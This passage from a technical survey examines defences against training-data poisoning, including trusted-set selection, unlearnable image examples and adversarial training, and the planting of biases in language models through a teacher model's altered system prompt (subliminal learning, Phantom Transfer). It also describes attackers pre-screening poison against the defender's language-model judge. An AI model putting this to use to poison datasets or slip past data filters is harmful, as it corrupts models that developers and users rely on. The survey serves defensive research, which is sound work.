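A developer without an outside source could draw its trusted set from the corpus at random. If a share ε of the corpus is poisoned, the chance that k such examples are all clean is only (1 − ε)ᵏ.

| Poisoned share of corpus | 20 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% | practically zero |

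Larger samples are therefore less likely to be free of poisoned data. When Zeng and colleagues gave the I-BAU defence 1,000 random images from a poisoned set of traffic signs, a simple patch attack still worked 96.6% of the time, only slightly less often than with no defence.

Their own method, Meta-Sift, assumes, like Jin and colleagues' filter, that training on clean examples doesn't help with poisoned ones. It therefore looks for the split of the corpus where training on one part gives the largest errors on the other. Several copies of the procedure score randomly cropped, rotated or blurred versions of each image, and the images with the highest average scores become the trusted set. In CIFAR-10 tests of twelve attacks, all 1,000 images it chose were clean, even when the attacker had poisoned 40% of the data or of the target class. With a trusted set chosen this way, I-BAU reduced the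 patch attack's success rate to 10.7%, slightly better than with a random set of clean images.

At 50% poison, Meta-Sift no longer produced a clean set for any of the twelve attacks. The images it selected contained 24% to 63% as much poison as a random selection would have. If half of a random selection is poisoned, 12% to 32% of the images Meta-Sift selected were poisoned, far more than most of the defences in the table could tolerate.

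Choosing a trusted set from a suspect corpus is circular, because the selection rule is itself a filter, and this one assumes that most of the data are clean. A defence that uses the selected images depends on the same assumption, even if its designers say it needs only a small clean set. If the attacker has replaced every example, any selection will contain only the attacker's examples.

People can inspect the examples without the same circularity, because they know what a cat looks like without consulting the corpus, but they can only check what they can see. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave each of them 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned. The inspectors caught 92% of the images whose only fault was a false label, and about 89% of those with both a trigger and a false label. They missed over 86% of the images that the attacker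 had changed slightly but left correctly labelled, which is close to what random guessing would miss.

They also rejected about 9% of the clean images. An inspection with these error rates, applied to 900 clean images and 100 subtly altered ones, would accept roughly 820 clean and 86 altered images, so the approved set would still be over 9% poisoned. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and people might do better with larger ones, though the study didn't test this.

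### Using known poison as well as known clean data

Han and colleagues reduce the problem by using a very small trusted set that deliberately includes poisoned examples. Their method, SAGE, needs 22 verified images for CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. The poisoned examples indicate what to look for, whereas a defence with only clean examples has to treat anything unusual as suspect.

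Training a classifier on 22 images would simply memorise them, so SAGE doesn't train on them at all:

1. Train a separate network on CIFAR-100, a different image collection, to convert pictures into lists of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists.
2. Compare each suspect image with all 22 verified images, and give each verified image a weight that rises steeply with its similarity to the suspect one.
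3. Add up the weights of the two poisoned references and divide by the total weight. Remove the suspect image if the result is at least 0.5.

The method removes an image only if the two poisoned references receive, on average, at least ten times the weight of a clean reference, because there are ten times as many clean references as poisoned ones.

The researchers first tested three attacks that slightly alter 500 of the 50,000 training images to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and removed between 769 and 995 images in total. This cut the attacks' success rate from 15–100% of trials to at most 5%. A rival filter, EPIC, matched that 5% in one test but removed about 20,000 images, compared with about 900 for SAGE. SAGE lowered accuracy by up to 5.1 percentage points when the researchers trained the final model from scratch.

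SAGE was less effective against backdoors. Four attacks that had worked about 90% of the time or more still worked 13%, 27%, 34% and 46% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only half of the poison, though this reduced one attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

The figure of 22 understates the work. All the verified images came from the poisoned dataset, where 1% of the images were poisoned, so an expert who picked images at random and never made a mistake would have to examine about 200 to find two poisoned ones. The 48 inspectors' results suggest a quick look wouldn't be enough. Less work would be needed if an investigation of an earlier attack had already found some poisoned images.

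The choice of clean references also affected how many images SAGE wrongly removed. In one comparison, it wrongly removed about 200 when the references were spread evenly across the classes and 1,500 to 2,200 when they were chosen at random.

SAGE compares each image only with the verified set, so in principle it doesn't need most of the corpus to be clean, but nobody has tested it on a mostly poisoned corpus. Han and colleagues also didn't test what happens if a poisoned image gets into the clean references, or if the attacker makes the poisoned images unlike one another. Variation among the poisoned images seems particularly serious with only two poisoned references.

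### An outside model in place of trusted examples

A trusted model can sometimes take the place of a trusted set. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use CLIP, a public model trained to match pictures with text, to check the labels in a suspect dataset. They also train a new model on the dataset for five rounds. They flag an image if CLIP gives its label a very low probability, or if the new model is unusually confident about it, which tends to happen when a model learns a trigger. Using CLIP's predictions as a guide, they then retrain the model to keep what it learned from the apparently clean images and unlearn the flagged ones. Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 0.2%.

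According to the accompanying text, the paper's tables headed "100% Poisoned Training Data" report results from using the whole of a partly poisoned dataset, not one in which every example was poisoned. The researchers used CLIP to extract a clean subset from it and gave that subset to four older defences. The "10% poisoned" results likewise come from a tenth of the dataset. The poisoned share was usually 5%. For attacks that leave labels correct it was 50%, presumably of the target class, since those attacks alter only that class.

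The older defences held the attack success rate to 20% or less in 23 of 44 tests when they used clean data equal to 5% of the training set. They did so in 35 tests when they used the subset extracted from the whole poisoned dataset, and in 25 when they used one extracted from a tenth of it. The subset extracted from the whole dataset contained about 70% of the data, compared with 5% for the clean set, which probably explains part of the improvement.

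The standard settings would not work if the whole dataset were poisoned. They exclude the 20% of images whose labels are least likely according to CLIP and the 20% that the new model fits best, so the "clean" subset always contains at least 60% of the dataset. If more than 40% of the images are poisoned, some of them must end up in that subset.

The method also depends on how accurately CLIP classifies the images. The standard version of CLIP classified only 13.4% of house-number photographs correctly, and one attack on that dataset still worked every time after the defence. Using a version with 38.8% accuracy reduced that attack's success rate to 2.6%. Xu and colleagues also tested the defence with three CLIP models that themselves contained backdoors, and attacks succeeded at most 0.6% of the time. But those backdoors used a simple patch that was easy to detect in the suspect model, so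 the result may not extend to subtler ones. CLIP was also trained on web data, and it is useful here because the attacker had no influence over it.

### Where trusted data can come from

The safest trusted data come from somewhere the attacker couldn't reach, and there are several ways to get them.

- **Older archives.** A copy made before the attack can't contain it. The developer needs to know roughly when the attack began, and the copy must have been somewhere the attacker couldn't rewrite. A firm that keeps its own record of past training data has an advantage here. Old copies are no help with recent topics.
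- **Signed sources.** A digital signature does the same job as a hash and also shows who released the file. It has the same blind spot for poison that was there from the start.
- **Independent collection.** The developer can take its own photographs or hire people to write answers. Meister and Valiant give the example of a company that wants students' opinions from a large survey that didn't record who was a student. It could hire a few students to rate a small random selection of products, then use their ratings to interpret the survey.
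- **Expert checking.** This suits labels, facts and computer code better than tiny changes to pictures. It works best when the expert has something outside the corpus to compare with, such as the original photograph.

Trusted data must also resemble the honest data that the developer wants to learn from. The theory assumes that verified examples are drawn at random from the same distribution as the honest data, and SAGE raised false alarms when some classes were missing from the trusted set. Well-checked encyclopedia articles, for example, would be a poor guide to which of several chatbots gives the best medical advice.

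A developer can test its inspectors as it would test a filter, by secretly adding known poison and counting how much they miss. It can also build two trusted sets separately and run the same defence with each. If the results differ sharply, at least one set is probably contaminated or unrepresentative. Agreement is weaker evidence that the sets are sound, because both might come from the same supplier.

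## Training when every example has been slightly altered

If an attacker can rewrite every example without limit, the developer can rely only on information from outside the corpus. But if the attacker can make only a small change to each example, a developer who knows roughly how large the changes are can sometimes train a good model without any clean examples.

### What small shifts do to an average

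Let x₁ to xₙ be the original points and x̃₁ to x̃ₙ the altered ones. The shift in the average is the average of the individual shifts, so if no point moves further than ρ,

‖average of x̃ − average of x‖ ≤ (1/n) Σ ‖x̃ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ρ.

The middle term is the average distance that the points move, and the argument still works if only this distance is limited. Statisticians call this kind of change a Wasserstein perturbation. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) contrasts it with limiting the corrupted share ε, which restricts how many points change but not how far they move. The paper's example is data from different hospitals, where small differences probably affect nearly every record.

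A limit on the average distance lets an attacker concentrate the damage in a few examples. With 1,000 readings and an average shift of 0.1, the attacker can move one reading by 100 and leave the rest alone. The mean of the readings moves by only 0.1, but the variance rises by about 10. Estimating the variance from such data therefore takes more care than estimating the mean, and *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) gives a general method for building estimators that tolerate this kind of corruption.

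Small shifts to every example make a fully corrupted share harder to handle, because outlier-resistant methods assume that the honest data have a limited spread, which the shifts can destroy. Many of these methods work anyway because, as Pittas and Pensia showed, the shifted data still contain a large well-behaved subset. If there are enough honest data and their variance is at most 1 in every direction, the error is √ε + ρ up to a constant factor, where ε is the fully corrupted share and ρ measures the size of the small shifts. With ε = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the outliers and the small shifts each contribute 0.1. For data closer to a bell curve, the outliers' contribution falls to about 0.02, so the small shifts matter more. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* had suggested that no efficient method could reach this accuracy for bell-shaped data.

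### Images altered to plant a false cue

Slight changes to every training example harm neural networks far more than they harm averages. In most image experiments, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 (written as 8/255), which people barely notice. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) altered every CIFAR-10 training image within this limit and left all the labels correct. A standard network's accuracy on normal test images fell from 94.56% to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes. Random noise of the same size lowered it only to 90.52%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the attack lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%.

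Huang and colleagues had introduced the term "unlearnable examples" earlier in 2021, and their method reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 19.85% in the same comparison. Fu, He and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* that a model learns by correcting its errors, so an image it already classifies correctly teaches it very little. Huang's method searches for the small change that makes each image as easy as possible to classify correctly. The added pattern reveals the label, so the model can ignore what the picture shows.

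Fowl and colleagues trained a model on clean data and then altered pictures until that model misclassified them, but kept the original labels. For example, a picture of a hen that the model now classified as an ostrich was still labelled "hen". A new model trained on such pictures learns that faint ostrich features mean "hen", which would explain why it does worse than chance. To check this, the researchers relabelled the pictures with the first model's wrong answers, so the altered hen was labelled "ostrich". Models trained on the relabelled pictures did almost as well as models trained on clean data.

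Researchers usually present unlearnable examples as a way for photographers or social networks to stop others from training on their pictures, and many papers call the person who alters the data the defender. For a developer who needs the data, the alteration is an availability attack regardless of motive.

The attack can take very little compute. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, added one random pattern to all the images of each class, which took about six seconds for CIFAR-10 and reduced accuracy to 10.12%. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, used a simple linear classifier to compute their patterns in under a minute on one GPU, and accuracy fell from 92.11% to 12.77%.

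Such faint patterns can be strong cues because an image contains so many numbers, 3,072 colour values in the case of CIFAR-10. If a class's pattern raises or lowers each value by 8/255, or about 3% of the full range, a detector can add up all the values, counting each as plus or minus to match the pattern. The pattern then contributes 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, to the total, while the picture's own values largely cancel out because they are unrelated to the pattern. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, built a detector of this kind that correctly classified 49,963 of 50,000 altered training images. On clean images, a linear classifier reached only 46.53% accuracy.

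A developer who tests the model on part of the same corpus will not notice that it fails on clean data. Zhu, Yu and Gao trained a model on images altered with Huang's method and measured 99.99% accuracy on altered images it had not seen in training, but only 10.02% on clean ones. Even a small trusted test set would reveal this failure.

The strength of the false cue can also be used to detect it. Zhu, Yu and Gao suggest training a very simple network on the suspect data and flagging the data if the network classifies more than about 70% of the training images correctly, since ordinary photographs are too hard for such a network. The test works even if every image is altered, because the standard of comparison comes from outside the corpus. However, it isn't foolproof. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that two attacks, including the one by Fowl and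 colleagues, left images about as hard for a linear classifier as clean ones.

### An example with two cues

Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using two numbers. The first is a real cue, such as the shape of the head, and equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The second is the brightness of one corner of the photograph, which is 0 when unaltered. An attacker changes it to +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs.

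The rules "cat if the first number is positive" and "cat if the second number is positive" now both fit the training data perfectly. Nothing in ordinary training favours the first, and a real network will tend to learn the second, because measuring brightness is much easier than recognising the shape of a head. On an unaltered photograph the second number is 0, so the second rule does no better than chance.

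Now require the model to give the same answer for every input within a radius r of each training example, counting each number separately.

| Radius | Real cue: cats | Real cue: dogs | Planted cue: cats | Planted cue: dogs | Cues that still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | both |
| 0.05 | 0.95 to 1.05 | −1.05 to −0.95 | 0.05 to 0.15 | −0.15 to −0.05 | both |
| 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | −1.1 to −0.9 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0 | real only |
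| 1 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | −0.9 to 1.1 | −1.1 to 0.9 | neither |

At a radius of 0.1, the second number can be 0 for both a cat and a dog, so no rule based on it alone is always right. The real cue still separates them easily. A radius of 0.05 is too small to remove the planted cue, and a radius of 1 also removes the real one.

### The bound behind adversarial training

Adversarial training applies the same requirement to thousands of inputs at once. For each altered example x̃ᵢ with label yᵢ, the developer searches within radius r for the version that the current model gets most wrong, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that version. Tao and colleagues proved why this helps when the training data themselves have been altered. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss of model f on input x with label y. If r is at least ρ, then

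(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ≤ (1/n) Σ max ℓ(f(z), yᵢ),

where each maximum is over all z with ‖z − x̃ᵢ‖ ≤ r.

The left side is the model's average loss on the original examples, which the developer has never seen. The right side is the quantity that adversarial training tries to reduce, and it involves only the altered data. The proof is short. Each original xᵢ lies within ρ of x̃ᵢ, so it is one of the points z in the search, and the loss there can't be greater than the maximum. (Tao and colleagues state the result for whole distributions of data rather than for n examples.)

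The radius has to be at least as large as the attacker's changes when both distances are measured the same way. The labels also have to be correct, because the attacker in this setting may alter only the inputs.

The bound is useful only if the right side can become small, which requires the real cues to be larger than the radius. They may need to be about twice as large, because the attacker can weaken them first. If the real cue in the example were 0.15 for cats and −0.15 for dogs, the attacker could shrink it to 0.05 and −0.05, and a radius of 0.1 would then wipe it out. The inequality would still be true, but the right side would be too large to guarantee much.

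In practice, the search finds only an approximate maximum, and a low loss on the original training images doesn't guarantee a low loss on new ones. The defence still worked well when Tao and colleagues tested it against six attacks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. Ordinary training gave 9% to 61% accuracy on clean test images, and adversarial training gave 83% to 87%. Adding random noise during training, instead of searching for the worst change, helped very little against most of the attacks.

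The radius doesn't always have to be as large as the attack limit. In another test, attacks could move each example a total distance of up to 0.5. The best radius was about 0.4 for two attacks, 0.25 for two others and only 0.1 for the random patterns. A radius larger than necessary slightly reduced accuracy.

Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean data from 94.62% to 85.18%, probably because some real cues are smaller than the radius. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with one strong cue and many weak ones that each point very slightly towards the right class. An attacker can reverse every weak cue with a tiny shift, from +0.01 to −0.01. A model that relies only on the strong cue is safe from this, but it loses the useful information in the weak cues.

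The method also takes more computing time. An ordinary training step takes one pass forward and back through the model to work out how to adjust the weights. Each step in the search for the worst version needs a similar pass, so a search of K steps requires about K + 1 times as much computing as ordinary training. With ten search steps, training takes about eleven times as much.

### Attacks designed to survive adversarial training

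An attacker who expects adversarial training can prepare for it. Fu and colleagues look for changes that keep the loss low even after the developer's search has made each image as hard as possible. They note that this can work only if the attacker's limit is larger than the developer's radius, because otherwise the search can undo the change. The bound rests on the same reasoning. Zhu, Yu and Gao proved that such attacks exist whenever the attacker's limit is more than four times the developer's radius.

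Zhu, Miao and colleagues compared a range of attacks, all limited to 8/255, and added their own, which makes the internal representations of altered images in the same class as similar as possible. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images for different radii of adversarial training.

| Training data | Ordinary training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.5% | 92.0% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 85.1% |
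| Huang and colleagues' attack | 24.2% | 52.8% | 84.3% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| Fu and colleagues' attack | 22.9% | 30.6% | 39.5% | 81.9% | 86.0% |
| ENTF, a 2023 attack | 92.0% | 81.4% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 75.7% |
| Zhu, Miao and colleagues' attack | 10.0% | 17.4% | 31.8% | 45.6% | 70.6% |

Fu and colleagues' attack defeats adversarial training when the training radius is at most half the size of the attack's changes, but not when the two are equal. The 2026 attack does some damage even at a radius of 8/255, where the bound applies. This is consistent with the bound, which guarantees a good result only if adversarial training can reach a low loss on the altered data.

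The ENTF attack harms only models that use adversarial training, so ordinary training defeats it. The developer has an advantage because the attacker must publish the altered images first. The developer can then try several defences and keep the one that does best on a trusted test set. With 1,000 trusted images, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, attack the real cues by moving images of different classes closer together. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 28.12% after ordinary training and 74.5% after adversarial training. They describe the second figure as a fall of 21.5%, relative to ordinary training on clean data. Adversarial training on clean data typically gives about 85% at a radius of 8/255, so the attack may account for only about half of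 the fall. The main text doesn't state the radius they used. Their proof is narrower than the title suggests, because it concerns the estimated overlap between classes in the altered data and doesn't set a limit on accuracy on clean images.

### Compression, colour and augmentation

Some defences need less computation and are designed to remove the planted pattern before training. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and many planted patterns consist of such detail. Zhu, Miao and colleagues found that a defence based on compression restored accuracy to over 80% against every attack they tested it on, including 81.35% against their own, compared with 70.6% from adversarial training. The developer has to compress each image only once. But compression also removes useful detail, and training on clean images compressed in the same way gave only 82.71% accuracy.

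Sometimes an even simpler change is enough. In tests by Liu and colleagues, converting images to greyscale during training raised accuracy against Huang's attack from about 25% to 89.15%, slightly above the result for clean images converted to greyscale. Against Fu's attack, however, accuracy reached only 69.35%. Blending pairs of images raised accuracy against Huang's attack to 48.26% in the same tests, but in tests by Zhu, Miao and colleagues, neither blending images nor cutting out part of each one helped much.

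Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) select the transformations automatically in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*. They first train a model on the altered images until it depends on the planted cue. Then they search combinations of up to 18 operations, such as rotating, blurring and changing colours, for those that most disrupt this model's predictions while keeping the picture recognisable. Finally, they train a new model. For part of this training, they compare several transformed versions of each image and use the one on which the new model's error is highest.

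This approach resembles adversarial training but defines a small change differently. It restored accuracy to 80.0% against Huang's attack, compared with 77.29% for operations chosen at random. Random choice did better against two attacks for which the researchers had not run a separate search. According to Dang and colleagues, an earlier augmentation defence increased training from 30 passes through the data to 200, so this approach may also take a lot of compute.

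Attackers have responded by altering colour as well as fine detail. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a faint pixel pattern with a slight colour shift that is uniform across each image and the same for every image in a class. Compression preserves broad differences in colour, so much of this shift remains. Measures of visual similarity restrict the colour shift, but the usual pixel limit doesn't apply to it. With seven defences, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 14.95% and 50.82%. A developer who trains with a radius of 8/255 has no guarantee against such an attack, because the original images may lie outside that radius.

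### What a little clean data or earlier training can do

Most attacks of this kind work only if the attacker alters nearly everything. Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 training set in which half the images were clean and half had been altered by Huang's method. A model trained on all of them reached 92.51% accuracy, slightly better than the 91.16% from the clean half alone. Adding unaltered photographs has a similar effect in the two-cue example. The second number in these photographs is 0, so the planted cue can't predict their labels and the model has to learn the real cue.

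Liu and colleagues argue that this is a basic property of unlearnable examples, but two other attacks are exceptions. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues' method was used to alter half the images, accuracy fell to 69.68%, so the developer would have done better to discard those images. In *Beyond Full Poisoning*, Zhe and Sakuma (2025) alter images so that training on a mixture of altered and clean data moves the model's weights towards those of a model deliberately trained on wrong labels. They report that accuracy fell by more than 30% with only part of the data altered, whereas earlier attacks weakened considerably once 20% of the data was clean. Their attacker needs some data similar to the developer's clean images, but not the images themselves.

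Earlier training on other data also helps, because a network that already recognises real objects has less need of the planted cue. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of an ImageNet-trained network on altered CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy ranged from 23% to 83% across six earlier attacks, compared with 84.10% after fine-tuning on clean data. The protection gradually disappeared as they replaced the trained layers with random ones, one layer at a time.

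They then designed an attack to overcome this protection. It tests each planted pattern on images of other classes and strengthens it until the network classifies a dog with the cat pattern as a cat. This makes the pattern outweigh the features the network has already learned. Accuracy fell to 14.40%, with the same limit of 8/255. A pretrained model is therefore a useful defence, but not a reliable one if the attacker expects it.

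### Why small changes are harder to define for text

Tao and colleagues' bound holds for any measure of distance, so it isn't limited to images. But the choice of distance matters even for images. In one test, they used pictures of a handwritten digit above a photograph, where the digit gave away the class. Adversarial training had earlier failed when it used the same radius for the whole picture. When Tao and colleagues instead allowed any change to the digit and none to the photograph, the model learned to use the photograph, and its accuracy with randomly chosen digits rose from about 49%, roughly chance for two classes, to about 90%.

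A developer working with text needs a measure of distance that treats the attacker's changes as small and changes in meaning as large. Counting changed words doesn't work, because a model that gave the same answer after every one-word change, including an added "not", could not tell a good review from a bad one. The attacker may also have changed ten words in each review without affecting its meaning.

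Allowing only changes between synonyms is more promising. Suppose an attacker rewrites every positive review to use "film" and every negative one to use "movie". If the developer trains the model to give the same answer for either word, the planted cue becomes useless, while "wonderful" and "dreadful" still separate the two classes. But this covers only the substitutions on the developer's list. The attacker could put the cue in punctuation, sentence order, paragraph length, or wording that looks harmless.

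The search for the worst version is also harder. With an image, the developer can calculate which way to change the pixels to increase the loss, then change them slightly in that direction. Words can't be changed slightly, and a text with 20 replaceable words and five choices for each has about 95 trillion versions. The developer could instead make small changes to the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, but replacing one word with another may change those numbers by much more than the radius.

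Tao, Fu, Li, Zhu and their colleagues tested image classifiers, often on pictures only 32 pixels wide. Restoring 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a language model could recover from altered text. Pretraining a language model also breaks one of the bound's conditions. An image classifier learns from separate labels, which the attacker leaves alone, but a language model learns to predict the text itself. Changing a word changes both the input for the words that follow and the answer the model is trained to give at that point. Adversarial training can make a model less sensitive to altered inputs, but it still trains the model to produce the altered answers.

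## Training on data written entirely by a compromised source

Text written by another model has no unaltered original to compare it with. A language model draws each answer from a set of probabilities that depend on its weights, the question, and any system prompt, which is text the model receives before the question. Anyone who changes the weights or the system prompt can shift these probabilities for every question at once. Many answers will be the same as before, but the developer can't tell which ones. An attacker can therefore make a dataset of any size suspect by adding a few words to the system prompt of the model that writes it.

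### Preferences passed on through lists of numbers

A student model can pick up a bias from a teacher model's answers even when those answers have nothing to do with the bias. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers put a love of cats into the teacher's system prompt and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned the student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then said "cat" more often than before, although its training data did not include the teacher's instructions.

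This worked reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that traits also pass through computer code and written-out reasoning. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that a developer could transmit a trait this way by accident.

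The effect seemed to depend on teacher and student starting from the same model. When Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o, the teacher's preference hardly transferred. They also demonstrated the effect in a small image network trained on meaningless outputs, provided that teacher and student began with the same random weights. A developer could apparently prevent the problem by using a teacher from another model family.

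The effect is also fragile. Most experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt.

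Students may mainly pick up a topic from their teacher, rather than the teacher's attitude towards it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers instructed either to love cats or to hate them. Students of cat-loving teachers named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, and students of cat-hating teachers did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if their teacher loved it and 3% of the time if their teacher hated it.

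### Phantom Transfer between unrelated models

Developers can't rely on choosing an unrelated teacher to protect them from the attack in *Phantom Transfer*, which produced the pro-British students described earlier. Draganov and colleagues generated their main datasets with two teachers, Google's Gemma-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The teachers wrote every answer under the attacker's instruction, so the datasets were 100% poisoned except where the researchers mixed in clean data. They trained four students: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and the open model OLMo-2.

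For the control, the teachers answered the same prompts with the same request to be brief, but without the instruction to favour anything. Students trained on these answers almost never named the target, which rules out brevity as the cause.

The attack worked for nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. For example, GPT-4.1 trained on Gemma-3's answers named Ronald Reagan as its favourite president 80% of the time, even after the researchers removed a random tenth of the data. In one exception, GPT-4.1 could not produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset. Draganov and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently well-aligned model may refuse to play a Stalin admirer, regardless of its system prompt.

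The strength of the attack is hard to predict. In a later test with three more student models, the Reagan dataset raised mentions of Reagan to 96% in Qwen3, 74% in Llama-3.1 and 6% in Gemma-4. The researchers also made datasets for 30 public figures and trained Gemma-3 models of three sizes on them. The largest model named 11 of the 30 at least ten percentage points more often than before. Mentions of seven others, including Angela Merkel and Pablo Picasso, did not increase.

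### Eleven defences against a fully poisoned set

Draganov and colleagues tested eleven data-level defences, including a baseline that removed 10% of the examples at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favourite after training on the part of Gemma-3's data that remained after each defence. "Informed" defences used details of the attack or a clean version of the same dataset, neither of which a real developer would have.

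| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% | 60% |
| Word frequency | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% | 63% |
| Word frequency, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% | 54% |
| Language-model judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% | 50% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% | 33% |
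| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% | 50% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% | 63% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% | 58% |
| Isolation Forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% | 57% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% | 32% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so chance alone could easily produce differences of ten points or so. Most of the defences are therefore indistinguishable from discarding a random tenth of the data.

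Having another model paraphrase every answer cut the attack's average success rate across the four targets from about 60% to 33% for the smaller student model. With the larger GPT-4.1 as the student, the average fell from about 57% to 39%, and pro-Stalin answers fell from 33% to 8%. Draganov and colleagues describe such reductions as marginal, which seems to understate the effect on the smaller model. But a student that gives the attacker's preferred answer a third of the time is still compromised, and the success rate for the UK target rose after paraphrasing.

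The classifier was the clearest success, eliminating the pro-Stalin effect and roughly halving the pro-Catholic one. It had a large advantage because the researchers trained it on clean examples and on poison for the same four targets, but it still put only about 30% of examples in the right one of five classes, when guessing would give 20%. It may also have discarded much of the data, since a classifier that spread its answers evenly over the five classes would throw away 80% of any dataset, clean or poisoned. Part of its success may therefore come from giving the student less data to train on.

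The judge and the word-frequency filter rarely detected the poison, with detection rates from 0.1% to 5.8% across the four targets. The basic versions also flagged 7.8% and 3.6% of the clean control set, so a flag was almost no evidence of poisoning. The word-frequency filter responded to features such as code formatting. The informed judge found some suggestive answers. In the pro-British data, it flagged the teacher's answer of tea and rain to a request for two examples of a liquid, and in the pro-Stalin data it flagged "Vostok77" as a suggested password. Removing these examples made little difference to most students.

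Detection rates were low partly because the researchers had already removed answers that a similar judge found suspicious. An attacker with access to the defender's filter can do the same. The basic versions of both defences did catch every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset. In another test, a judge given the attacker's code removed all 1,035 examples with a hidden message and none of the 1,035 ordinary ones.

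### Whether the outlier filters had a fair test

Draganov and colleagues used a separate language model to convert each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, then ran four filters on those lists. Two of the filters, activation clustering and spectral signatures, need a clean majority for comparison. The third, SPECTRE, refines spectral signatures, and the fourth, Isolation Forest, is a general method for finding unusual data points.

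A dataset written entirely by the attacker's teacher has no clean majority, so the filters were bound to fail. The result accurately shows what would happen to a developer who bought a wholly poisoned dataset and relied on such a filter, but it doesn't show whether the filters could find the same poison in mostly clean data.

The other defences relied on information from outside the corpus. The word-frequency filter compared the data with a reference dataset, the informed judge used a description of the attack, and the classifier used labelled examples. These defences did not need most of the data to be clean, so their poor results are stronger evidence that the poison is hard to see in individual examples.

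A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a typical answer is 1% more likely to come from a pro-British teacher than from a neutral one. No judge could reasonably remove an answer on such weak evidence. But if the answers are independent, 1,000 of them together give odds of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000 to 1, that the teacher was pro-British. A student trained on the whole set can therefore learn a pattern that is almost invisible in any one answer. A defender could in principle detect the same pattern by examining the whole set, but would need to know which two kinds of teacher to compare.

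### Why the poisoned share mattered

Draganov and colleagues trained Gemma-3 on mixtures of clean and pro-Catholic examples to see how clean data affects the attack. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 as with 4,000 in a set of 10,000. This suggests that its success depends on the proportion of poisoned data, whereas Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents.

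In the comments on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a 2026 follow-up post by Draganov and colleagues, a reader suggested that clean data counteracts Phantom Transfer because the attack tries to change an attitude that affects all of a model's answers, and every clean example trains the model to answer neutrally. In the reader's account, clean data can't counteract a rare trigger because it never contains one.

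The difference is easy to see in a simplified model. Let t be the student's general tone, from 0 (neutral) to 1 (as pro-Catholic as the teacher), and let p be the poisoned share. If training minimises the average squared error,

p(1 − t)² + (1 − p)t²,

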